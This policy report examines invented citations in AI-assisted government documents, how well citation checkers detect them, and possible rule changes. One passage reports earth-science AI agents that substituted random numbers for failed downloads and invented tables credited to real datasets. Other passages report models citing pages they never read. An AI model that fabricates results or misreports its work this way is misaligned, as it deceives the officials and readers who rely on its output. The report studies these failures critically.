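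### The legal risk of AI-written rules

The APA does not forbid agencies to draft regulations with AI. Some agencies are adopting the technology quickly, and the Transportation Department's plan to have Gemini draft rules has drawn warnings, including one from Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that using AI in rulemaking creates new legal risks for agencies, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

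Invented sources are the most obvious of those risks. Judges normally presume that officials considered the evidence properly. A preamble often cites dozens of studies, and if opponents find that two of them do not exist, they will ask whether anyone checked the rest and have a reason to question that presumption.

An AI-written explanation can be open to legal challenge even if every citation is accurate, because the APA requires the agency's own reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was "contrived". Suppose transportation officials chose a braking standard because it was cheap to enforce, and Gemini then wrote ten pages about crash statistics that nobody had considered. The preamble would look thorough, but it would not explain the actual decision. But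 opponents would find this hard to prove, because the drafts and prompts would probably not be in the record.

AI could also cause an agency to miss a comment. The Transportation Department already uses AI to sort comments. If the software filed a detailed objection to a study under "negative" and no official read it, the agency might issue the final rule without answering it. A court could send the rule back for that reason alone, even if the objection was wrong.

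A court that finds such an error does not always cancel the rule. Judges sometimes send it back to the agency for a better explanation but leave it in force, usually when the agency seems likely to justify the rule and cancelling it would be disruptive. A safety regulation that cited an invented study might therefore continue to apply for months while officials looked for a real study to support it.

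## Can software find fabricated citations reliably?

Software can find most nonexistent citations, but it also flags many real works, so somebody has to check the results. It catches misattributed citations less consistently, and it is weakest at detecting the MAHA report's biggest problem, which was real studies that do not support the report's claims. A person can look up seven footnotes by hand, as in the Hennepin County case. For a report with 500, software could save days of work, but only if it rarely flags genuine references.

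### How often current models invent references

The best-known fabrication rates are out of date. In 2023 Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that OpenAI's models supplied for short literature reviews and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its citations and GPT-4 18 percent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* recounts that test and reports a much larger one of 69,557 citations from ten newer models working without web search. The share with no confirmed match in the databases ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates overstate fabrication because more than half of the unmatched references scored just below the cutoff for a match and were probably real works with garbled details. Most of the ten models were also small and cheap.

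Larger models fabricate fewer references, but the rate depends heavily on the task. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers, without web search. Their software matched 78.3 percent of the references to real works when the model used little reasoning effort, and 84.8 percent when it used more. The share with no plausible match fell from 12.4 to 6.8 percent.

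*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* set a harder task. Each model read a passage with one reference removed and had to supply it in full. Across all models, 55.4 percent of the answers named a paper that did not turn up in any of four databases, compared with 35.3 percent for five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2 percent, mainly because it declined to answer about half the time. Of the answers it gave, 21.3 percent were fabricated.

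An analyst who wants a source for one particular sentence, as in the air filter example, is closer to doing this task than Mobini's. But the biomedical test may exaggerate the risk, because the removed reference was itself fake in 50 of its 69 passages, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

Web search usually makes invented citations rarer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that 1 to 2 percent of the web addresses the chatbots cited were invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found rates of 3 to 13 percent in somewhat older models. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, while OpenAI's equivalent invented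 3.5 percent.

Not every test found that search helps. *GhostCite* (2026) found invalid citation rates of 14 to 95 percent across 13 models, and online search had no consistent effect. One possible reason is that a model with a search tool can still write a reference from memory. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with search by giving them a paper's title and first author and asking for the full reference. Only 50.9 percent of their entries were completely correct, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. That gap should have been much smaller if the models had copied the details from what they found online.

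Current chatbots with search are more likely to misdescribe a real paper than to invent one. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found the same pattern in 641 references from mid-2025 models. Of these, 22 were invented and 408 cited real papers but got at least one detail wrong.

### How a checker works

Most citation checkers follow roughly the same procedure, though many stop before the last step.

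1. The software extracts each reference and splits it into authors, title, journal, year and any identifier. This step catches nothing by itself, but mistakes here spoil the rest. If a title runs over a page break and the software keeps only half of it, a real article will look as if it is missing.
2. It resolves the identifier by following the DOI or web address. This exposes a dead DOI, and one that leads to an unrelated paper if the software compares the two titles. It cannot test references without identifiers, which include most old reports and many books and agency documents.
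3. It searches for the title in bibliographic databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and PubMed. This is the step that should expose Harmon and Ortega (2019). It fails on real works that the databases do not hold, such as a 1978 state report on school ventilation or a German study cited under a translated title.
4. It compares the authors, journal and year with the database record, which can reveal a misattributed citation.
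5. It retrieves the text and tests whether it supports the claim. Only this step can catch an unsupported citation. If the article is behind a paywall, the software may have nothing but the abstract to go on.

Web addresses are a particular problem in government reports, which cite many web pages. A dead link may once have worked, so Rao and colleagues look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. If there is no copy, they treat the address as probably invented, although the archive is incomplete. Their tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When they opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89 percent were working pages or pages that had blocked the software.

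Access also varies by field. In the BibTeX study, software retrieved official records for 96.7 percent of quantum computing papers but only 49.4 percent of medical ones, largely because of paywalls. PubMed supplied many of the missing records, but a checker without it would do badly on a health report.

The comparison in step 4 requires a decision about how much error to tolerate. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepts scores of 80 or more. Suppose Harmon and Ortega did publish their study, but in 2014 and in a nursing journal. The footnote would lose only the 20 points for the year, because the journal isn't scored, and would pass with exactly 80. A stricter rule would catch this error, but it would also flag many harmless typing mistakes.

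### How well checkers perform

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong authors to works they could not trace. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes that tool, which is designed to check a paper offline in seconds on an ordinary laptop. The tool searches stored copies of three databases that mostly cover computer science and physics, so it would probably flag much of a health report's bibliography.

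Language models can also check citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on 2,526 references. Most of the bad references contained errors the researchers had planted. Without looking anything up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16.1 percent of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the good ones but missed about half of the bad ones. Most models struggled with titles that were one or two words off and with author lists taken from another paper.

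Letting the models look up references did not fix this. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99 percent of the bad references but wrongly flagged 43.1 percent of the good ones. Models with these tools tended to label a reference fake as soon as one search found nothing, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases all lack it.

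Their best design runs conventional lookup software first and passes only the uncertain references to a model. It caught 99 percent of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of the good ones. They treat this as an upper limit, because they developed the lookup software alongside the test. The good references also came mainly from large machine learning conferences, which the databases cover well.

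*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* describes a cheaper method for people who mark dissertations. Markers give an ordinary chatbot written instructions to check that each cited work exists and then that its details are right, and they read the sources themselves only for the most important claims. In a pilot with 100 citations, 10 of them nonexistent, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine. Both were less reliable on another 10 references with corrupted details. The pilot results do not include how many of the 80 genuine references were wrongly flagged, so they do not show how much work the method would create for an agency.

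*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes two ways to spot fabricated references without a database. The first is to compare the answers of several models. References given by at least three models matched a real work 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for those given by only one. An analyst could therefore put the same question to several chatbots, though this favors famous papers over obscure ones. The second is a program that uses only the wording of a reference. Invented references tend to list fewer authors, for example, and rarely use "et al." Given one real and one fabricated reference, the program ranks them correctly about 88 percent of the time. An analyst could use it to decide which footnotes to check first, but it isn't accurate enough to justify accusing anyone of fabrication.

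### GPTZero's scan of the MAHA report

The only published test of a citation checker on a federal report comes from GPTZero, which sells the checker. *Making America Hallucinate Again?*, by Esau, Cui and Shmatko, describes how the company ran its Bibliography Scan on the MAHA report's 522 footnotes on May 29, 2025, at the request of a media outlet. The tool searches the web for each source and marks it green if it finds the source, yellow if it finds something similar and red if it finds nothing. It then rates whether the source supports the claim.

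The scan marked seven sources red and dozens yellow, including one that reporters had identified as fabricated. GPTZero's final list named nine sources as fabricated, including four that the company's comparison did not credit to any news outlet. The White House replaced two of those four by the next day, which suggests they were wrong, but left the other two unchanged. One of the unchanged sources was a Cigna survey on loneliness that the tool could not find online, though the page may have moved.

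The tool did worse on misattributed citations. Esau and colleagues list 13 real sources cited with significant errors, such as a wrong author or journal, that the White House fixed by May 30. The tool had found the real work behind each one. GPTZero acknowledges that the scan tended to mark such references green because the company had designed the tool to avoid false alarms. An official who looked only at the red and yellow marks would have missed many of them.

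In at least one case, the tool correctly assessed whether a source supported a claim. It found Mariana Figueiro's study of screens and sleep, identified it as a study of young adults, and rated it neutral on a claim about children.

Esau and colleagues say the tool would have caught most of the errors the White House corrected. They do not say how many of the yellow flags were false alarms or how many unsupported citations the tool missed. Someone could test the tool independently against the ratings Marcus and colleagues posted for 154 of the report's citations.

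### Checking a report with 500 references

Suppose a report has 500 references and 10 are fake, slightly more than GPTZero's count for the MAHA report. A checker that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 3 percent of the real references will flag 9 or 10 fakes and about 15 real references, or about 24 in total. If a person needs 15 minutes per flag to search for the title, look through the journal issue and find the author's publication list, checking them all will take about six hours.

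Those rates are assumptions. The table replaces them with rates from the two tests of checkers.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Flags in a 500-reference report | Fakes among them | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 95% | 3% | 24 | 9 or 10 | 6 |
| Lookup software, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Kim and colleagues) | 99% | 3.7% | 28 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory (Kim and colleagues) | 91.6% | 16.1% | 88 | 9 | 22 |
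| HalluCiteChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | 55% | 28% | 144 | 5 or 6 | 36 |
| RefChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | 97% | 51% | 258 | 10 | 65 |

The hours for the last three are probably too high, because a single search could find many of the articles they falsely flag. But a person could search for all 500 titles without software in about 17 hours, at two minutes each, so a checker that flags half the bibliography saves little or no time.

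Both tests used mostly scholarly references. Government reports also cite statistical tables, web pages and old agency documents, which would cause more false flags. Unlike an outsider, an agency can ask the person who drafted the report for a copy of each flagged source. CDC's planned AI review tools could work this way if they check references at all.

Even the assumed checker would often miss a fabricated citation. If it has a 95 percent chance of catching each one independently, it would miss at least one in about 40 percent of reports that contain 10.

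### What software still misses

**Unsupported citations.** Chatbots with web search can cite real pages without opening them. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had recently changed. GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, answered from the short extracts in its search results, without opening a page, 53.6 percent of the time. In one case it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was head of PayPal and cited the company's own website, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. A link checker would pass that citation. Across seven model setups, 6.4 percent of graded answers based only on extracts had a citation that contradicted them, compared with 2.3 percent when the model had opened the page it cited.

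Software can judge some of these cases. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* used language models to test whether sources supported each claim, and human checkers agreed with 93 percent of a sample of the models' judgments. It found that at least 15 to 20 percent of the claims in chatbot answers had no support in any page the chatbot retrieved. But deciding whether a web page contains a fact is easier than deciding whether a study of one Texas Medicaid program supports a statement about the whole country. Even the psychologists who rated the MAHA report's citations did not always agree.

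A citation can also be real but irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026), which compares AI research systems, found that one system, InternAgent-1.5, drew about 40 percent of its valid citations from unrelated fields. A checker that only confirms that cited works exist would accept these citations.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes AI agents for earth science that filled in missing results with random numbers when a download failed. During development, the agents also invented tables and attributed them to real datasets. Looking up the dataset would show only that it exists, so somebody would have to rerun the analysis or read the code to detect the fabrication. The developers now require a tool that cannot reach its source to report the failure instead of substituting numbers.

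**Weak or machine-written papers.** A database entry shows that a paper was published, but not whether the work is sound. Published papers can also contain fake references. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit that found at least one fake reference in about 1 in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026. Detecting AI-written text would not help much, because good papers use AI too. The 26-model biomedical study cites an estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

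A citation checker looks only at the works a report cites, so it would not detect relevant studies that the report leaves out. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots with web search by asking for evidence on 20 medical questions that expert reviewers had recently examined. On average, an answer included 39.2 percent of the studies the experts had relied on, and the chatbots favored larger trials.

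### Do better models solve the problem?

Better models generally invent fewer references, though not always. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that the share of unmatched references fell from 45.3 to 11.4 percent between two generations of small OpenAI models, but rose from 48.8 to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Haiku models. These studies tested models released by mid-2026, so newer ones may do better.

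Giving a model a way to check its own work helps more reliably. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 their link checker, the share of its cited links that were dead fell from 16 to 0.6 percent. In the BibTeX study, letting models revise their references against official records raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9 to 78.3 percent. A drafting tool can also keep a list of the sources it found. In one literature review by the earth science agents, 7 of 21 cited DOIs had not appeared in any search result, so the developers now compare every DOI with the sources the agent retrieved.

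The remaining errors are harder to see. In the biomedical test, when models named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were almost always right, but the author list was correct only about half the time. The models usually gave the right first author and invented the others. A reader who clicked the link would reach the right article and probably not compare the names.

A checker's flags also become less reliable when there are fewer fakes. If a better model leaves only 2 invented sources among 500 references, the checker with the assumed rates will still flag about 15 real ones. Only one flagged source in nine will be fake, compared with four in ten before. Staff who keep finding that flagged sources are genuine may start dismissing flags without looking up the sources.

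## Which changes to the rules would close the gaps?

The change most likely to have kept false citations out of both the MAHA report and HHS's 2026 funding notices is a rule that someone must open every cited source before publication and sign a record of having done so. OMB could adopt such a rule without Congress. The main information quality bill in Congress, the Information Quality Assurance Act, would strengthen the rules on evidence behind regulations, but it probably would not have prevented either failure.

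### The Information Quality Assurance Act

Representative Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (H.R. 6329) in the U.S. House on December 1, 2025. The bill gives OMB a year to update its Guidelines so that they expressly cover influential information behind rules and guidance. Each agency then has another year to revise its own guidelines and make sure it relies on the best reasonably available information that suits the purpose.

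The bill would also require agencies to place the "critical factual material" they relied on in the public docket, the file on each rulemaking that anyone can read, along with a citation to any other source they used. If an agency invites comments on a proposal, it would have to let people comment on that material too. If it then revises the material in a way that could affect the outcome, it would have to post the revision.

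Courts already require much of this for regulations. *Information Quality Assurance Act* (2024), a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs report on an earlier version of the bill, traces the duty to disclose evidence to D.C. Circuit decisions such as *Portland Cement*. The APA's text does not state this duty, the Supreme Court has never formally recognized it, and some judges have questioned it. Agencies and scholars also disagree about whether the IQA applies to rulemaking. The bill would settle that question and make the disclosure duty harder for a court to discard.

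The 2024 version passed the House 377 to 4 and the Senate committee 12 to 1, but went no further. The House passed the current bill 362 to 1 on February 24, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the same committee the next day, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (2025). Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who cast the only committee vote against the 2024 version, now chairs the committee. The committee's report does not include his reason for that vote.

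The committee's chief clerk recorded in *Business Meeting on August 6, 2026* (Kilbride, 2026) that the committee approved a hiring bill, which the House had debated on the same day as H.R. 6329, and another bill on agency guidance. There is no public sign that the committee has acted on H.R. 6329. The bill is also not on the list of laws signed between September 30 and November 3 in the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026). It will die if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

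Supporters in both parties mostly talk about regulation. In the floor debate (Congressional Record, 2026), William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, said courts strike down rules every year because agencies relied on inadequate information. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, stressed that the public could respond to the models and methods agencies use. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) and allied groups want more scrutiny of guidance, which agencies can often issue without inviting comments. Nobody in the debate mentioned invented sources, although the MAHA report had come out nine months earlier.

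Nobody spoke against the bill, but one practical objection is that it authorizes no new money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the 2024 version would cost $20 million from 2024 to 2029, half of it for rewriting guidelines. By that estimate, each agency would spend less than $500,000 on the rewriting, plus about $40,000 a year to publish supporting material. These are small sums, but agencies would have to find them in existing budgets.

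A second concern is litigation. The 2024 Senate version stated that it created no new rights to judicial review, and the current House bill has no such clause. Courts would probably still refuse to enforce the House bill directly because, like the IQA, it orders OMB to issue instructions to agencies. But companies' lawyers could argue that it creates a right to judicial review, which the Senate version ruled out.

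### Would the bill have covered the two cases?

The bill covers only information that agencies use to develop or issue rules and guidance, or publish to explain them. It would not have applied in May 2025, when the White House published the MAHA report citing invented studies, because the report was neither a rule nor guidance. If an agency later based a regulation on the report, the bill would cover the report's evidence.

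It is less clear whether the bill would cover the funding notices. The bill does not define "rule" or "guidance". HHS's notices resemble a rule because they announced a general policy on who could get grants. However, the Senate committee intended the 2024 version to cover only guidance that already has a public administrative record, and HHS could argue that the notices were not guidance of that kind.

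Coverage might not have helped, because an agency that has no right to republish a journal article can cite it instead of posting a copy. HHS could have listed the two apparently nonexistent articles in the docket just as it did in the footnotes, and nobody would have had to check that they existed.

One requirement comes closer to a check that a source exists. If an agency withholds material because someone else owns the rights, it may identify the owner and explain how to request a full copy. To do this for Harmon and Ortega, an official would have to look up the journal's publisher, and might then discover that it had never published the article. But the official could also copy the journal's address from its website without searching for the article.

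The duty to post revisions would also let the public see if an agency replaced an invented study after the comment period. But the duty ends when the agency publishes the final version, so it would not have stopped the White House from replacing sources in the published MAHA report without marking the changes.

### An official who signs for the sources

A certification rule would require a named official to sign a statement that someone had opened every source and found that it supported the claim it was cited for. There is no public sign that a federal agency or member of Congress has formally proposed such a rule for government reports. The closest measure in force is ENISA's 2026 rule on verifying references, which does not require a named person to sign for them.

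A signature alone would add little. Lawyers who sign a filing in federal court already certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers still submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The signature did not prevent the error, though it made clear who was responsible.

The rule would work better if officials had to keep a record for each source, with a saved copy and the passage that supports the claim. They could not save a copy of a study that doesn't exist. The record would also expose many citations that don't support their claims. For example, an official who cited a study of college students for a claim about children would have to find a passage in it about children.

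If each entry takes 15 minutes, HHS could have checked the seven articles in its funding notices in under two hours. The MAHA report's 522 footnotes would have taken about 130 hours, or more than three weeks for one person. This was feasible, because the commission had 100 days and could have divided the work among several people. An agency that publishes hundreds of documents a year could require the full record only for influential information, and just a title search for each citation in everything else.

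The strongest objection to requiring officials to certify their references is that they might cite less. A report with 50 well-checked references is easier to certify than one with 500, but readers would have a harder time testing claims that no longer had a source. Officials might also delegate the signature to any available junior employee. OMB could reduce both risks by applying the rule to factual claims, so that an important claim without a source also needed an explanation.

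### Automatic checks with published results

A second option is to check every reference with software and publish the results next to the report. The software would mark each reference as found, found with different details, or not found, and staff would explain every reference in the last two groups. Agencies would have a strong reason to resolve doubtful references before publication, because reporters would look first at the ones marked "not found".

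No government in the cases so far has made this compulsory for its own reports. Newfoundland and Labrador comes closest, since it reserves the right in its tender documents to use its own tools to assess bidders' use of AI.

Judging by GPTZero's scan of the MAHA report, a compulsory check would have given the White House enough warning to stop publication. It would have been less effective on the funding notices, where it should have flagged the two apparently nonexistent articles but could have missed the three misattributed ones. Still, an official who learned that two of seven sources could not be found would have had good reason to check the rest.

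With the best checkers, staff would need about seven hours to review the flags on a 500-reference report. The strongest objection is that a clean result could give false confidence, because the software would miss many unsupported citations. The published results should therefore state what the software checked, so that officials do not assume a reference marked "found" is accurate.

### Disclosure of AI use

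Disclosure has more support in Congress than certification or automatic checks. Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced the Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling (REAL) Act on December 10, 2025. It would require federal agencies and officials to label AI-generated images and videos, and some AI-generated text, according to Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill would force government agencies to label AI content*. WTFVote's *To require disclosure of the use of content by Federal officials* (2025) records that the House sent the bill to the Oversight committee the day it was introduced. The bill has shown no public sign of progress since.

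Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, made a narrower proposal. Her *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have required the Defense Department to disclose whether and how it used generative AI to prepare each report or briefing it gives Congress. The amendment would not have covered HHS or the White House.

Disclosure takes very little effort, and ENISA already requires its staff and contractors to acknowledge any use of AI in public documents. The main objection is that disclosure does not verify anything, so a report could carry an accurate AI label and still cite a study that nobody wrote. Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch similarly said that the problem with the MAHA report was its false citations, not necessarily the use of AI, according to Law360's *MAHA Report's Fake Citations a Red Flag for Experts*. He said that either nobody had checked the report or the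 people who checked it lacked the necessary knowledge.

People may also fail to disclose AI use, as authors apparently did at the computing conferences where papers contained false references. HHS did not answer reporters' questions about AI in the MAHA report, so it probably would not have volunteered a label. If AI drafting becomes normal, nearly every document will have the same label and readers will learn little from it.

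A disclosure rule could still help after a failure if it required drafters to keep the prompts and AI answers they used to find sources. Investigators could then trace an invented study to its origin and more easily tell an honest mistake from recklessness. But the rule would not have kept the invented studies out of either document.

### Court enforcement of correction requests

The Heritage Foundation's *Government Misinformation* (Bakst, 2021) proposes the most far-reaching change, which is for Congress to let people sue under the APA when an agency mishandles a correction request. Bakst compares this to the right to sue under the Freedom of Information Act when an agency refuses to release records. Judges would decide whether information was accurate, reliable and unbiased, and whether the agency had followed its procedures, but would not decide policy.

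Bakst also wants Congress to list when peer review is required, so that agencies cannot avoid it by classifying a document differently. His main example is the technical document behind the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The EPA's inspector general concluded in 2011 that the document was a highly influential scientific assessment, but the EPA disputed that it was a scientific assessment at all. Bakst would also end the exclusion for press releases, which OMB had recommended that agencies narrow.

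Critics on the left object that companies would use the courts to delay regulation. The Center for Progressive Reform studied a sample of requests and concluded that industry routinely asked for much more than corrections, often to challenge rules that were already long overdue. Its scholar Sidney Shapiro told Congress that the process caused delay and imposed "unknown, but likely substantial, opportunity costs" (Shapiro 2005). The small number of requests since then is only partly reassuring, because many companies may not have bothered knowing that no court would enforce the Act. Court enforcement would remove that reason for not filing.

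Court enforcement would also have added little in the two cases. A court could have ordered a correction to the MAHA report only after someone had requested one and waited for a refusal, long after the White House had replaced the invented sources. The plaintiffs who challenged the funding notices could already sue under the APA. The right to sue would matter more for a reader or doctor with no money at stake, and in cases where an agency refused to remove a false source. The threat of a lawsuit might also make agencies check more carefully, though it did not do so at HHS, which already faced lawsuits over its grant policies.

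A narrower law could meet most of the objection. Congress could let courts decide only whether an agency replied on time and whether a cited source exists. A judge could settle the second question with a publisher's record, and a company that merely disagreed with the EPA's reading of 50 real studies would gain nothing. The drawback is that courts could not review whether a real source supports the agency's claim, but that question would also give opponents of a regulation the most to argue about.

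### Contract terms after the foreign cases

The lasting reforms abroad have been contract terms and internal rules. Newfoundland and Labrador's disclosure requirement for bidders and ENISA's limits on contractors' use of AI are both weak because they depend on what the contractor reports. A firm can describe its planned use of AI accurately in a bid and still deliver a report with invented footnotes. A stronger term would require the contractor to submit a copy of each source with the draft, and let the government withhold the final payment until it had them. A contractor could not supply a copy of a nonexistent article, and the contractor would do most of the work of checking.

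OMB already sets contract terms for AI by memorandum. In a December 2025 memorandum on language models, OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and told them to create a way for employees to report outputs that violate the memorandum's principles. One of those principles is that models should answer factual questions truthfully, so employees could arguably report an invented study. But the memorandum covers contracts for the models themselves, not contracts for consultants' reports. It also expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

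Contract terms would probably not have changed either American case, because there is no public sign that a consultant wrote the MAHA report or the funding notices.

### What OMB could do without Congress

OMB has broad authority to tighten the rules itself. ACUS describes the IQA as an instruction to OMB to issue policy and procedural guidance to agencies. OMB has already used this authority to require appeals and peer review, which the Act does not mention. OMB could therefore amend the Guidelines to require proof that each cited source exists, a signed record, automatic checks and a permanent log of corrections.

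| Change | Would it have stopped the MAHA report's invented studies? | Would it have stopped the funding notices' false references? | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Quality Assurance Act | No, because the report was not a rule or guidance | Probably not; the bill may not cover the notices, and a citation can be enough | Congress, though OMB could adopt much of it |
| Signed record for every source | Yes, if staff did the checks and the rule bound the White House | Yes, if staff did the checks | OMB |
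| Automatic checks with published results | Most of them | Two of five, and possibly the rest after a closer look | OMB |
| Disclosure of AI use | No | No | OMB for agencies, or Congress |
| Court enforcement of correction requests | No, but it could force a later correction | No, and the plaintiffs could already sue | Congress |

If OMB issued a rule, a later director could withdraw it, and courts would not enforce it for readers who found a false source. Congress could fix both problems, and only Congress can provide new money for checking sources.

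It is also unclear whether the IQA covers the White House. Its definition of an agency includes the Executive Office of the President, so OMB could say that its Guidelines apply to a presidential commission's report. But the Supreme Court held in 1980, in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee*, that similar words in the Freedom of Information Act exclude the president's immediate staff, and White House lawyers could argue that the IQA does too. Congress could remove the doubt by naming reports of presidential commissions in the law. Otherwise, the signed record would depend on the White House's willingness to comply.
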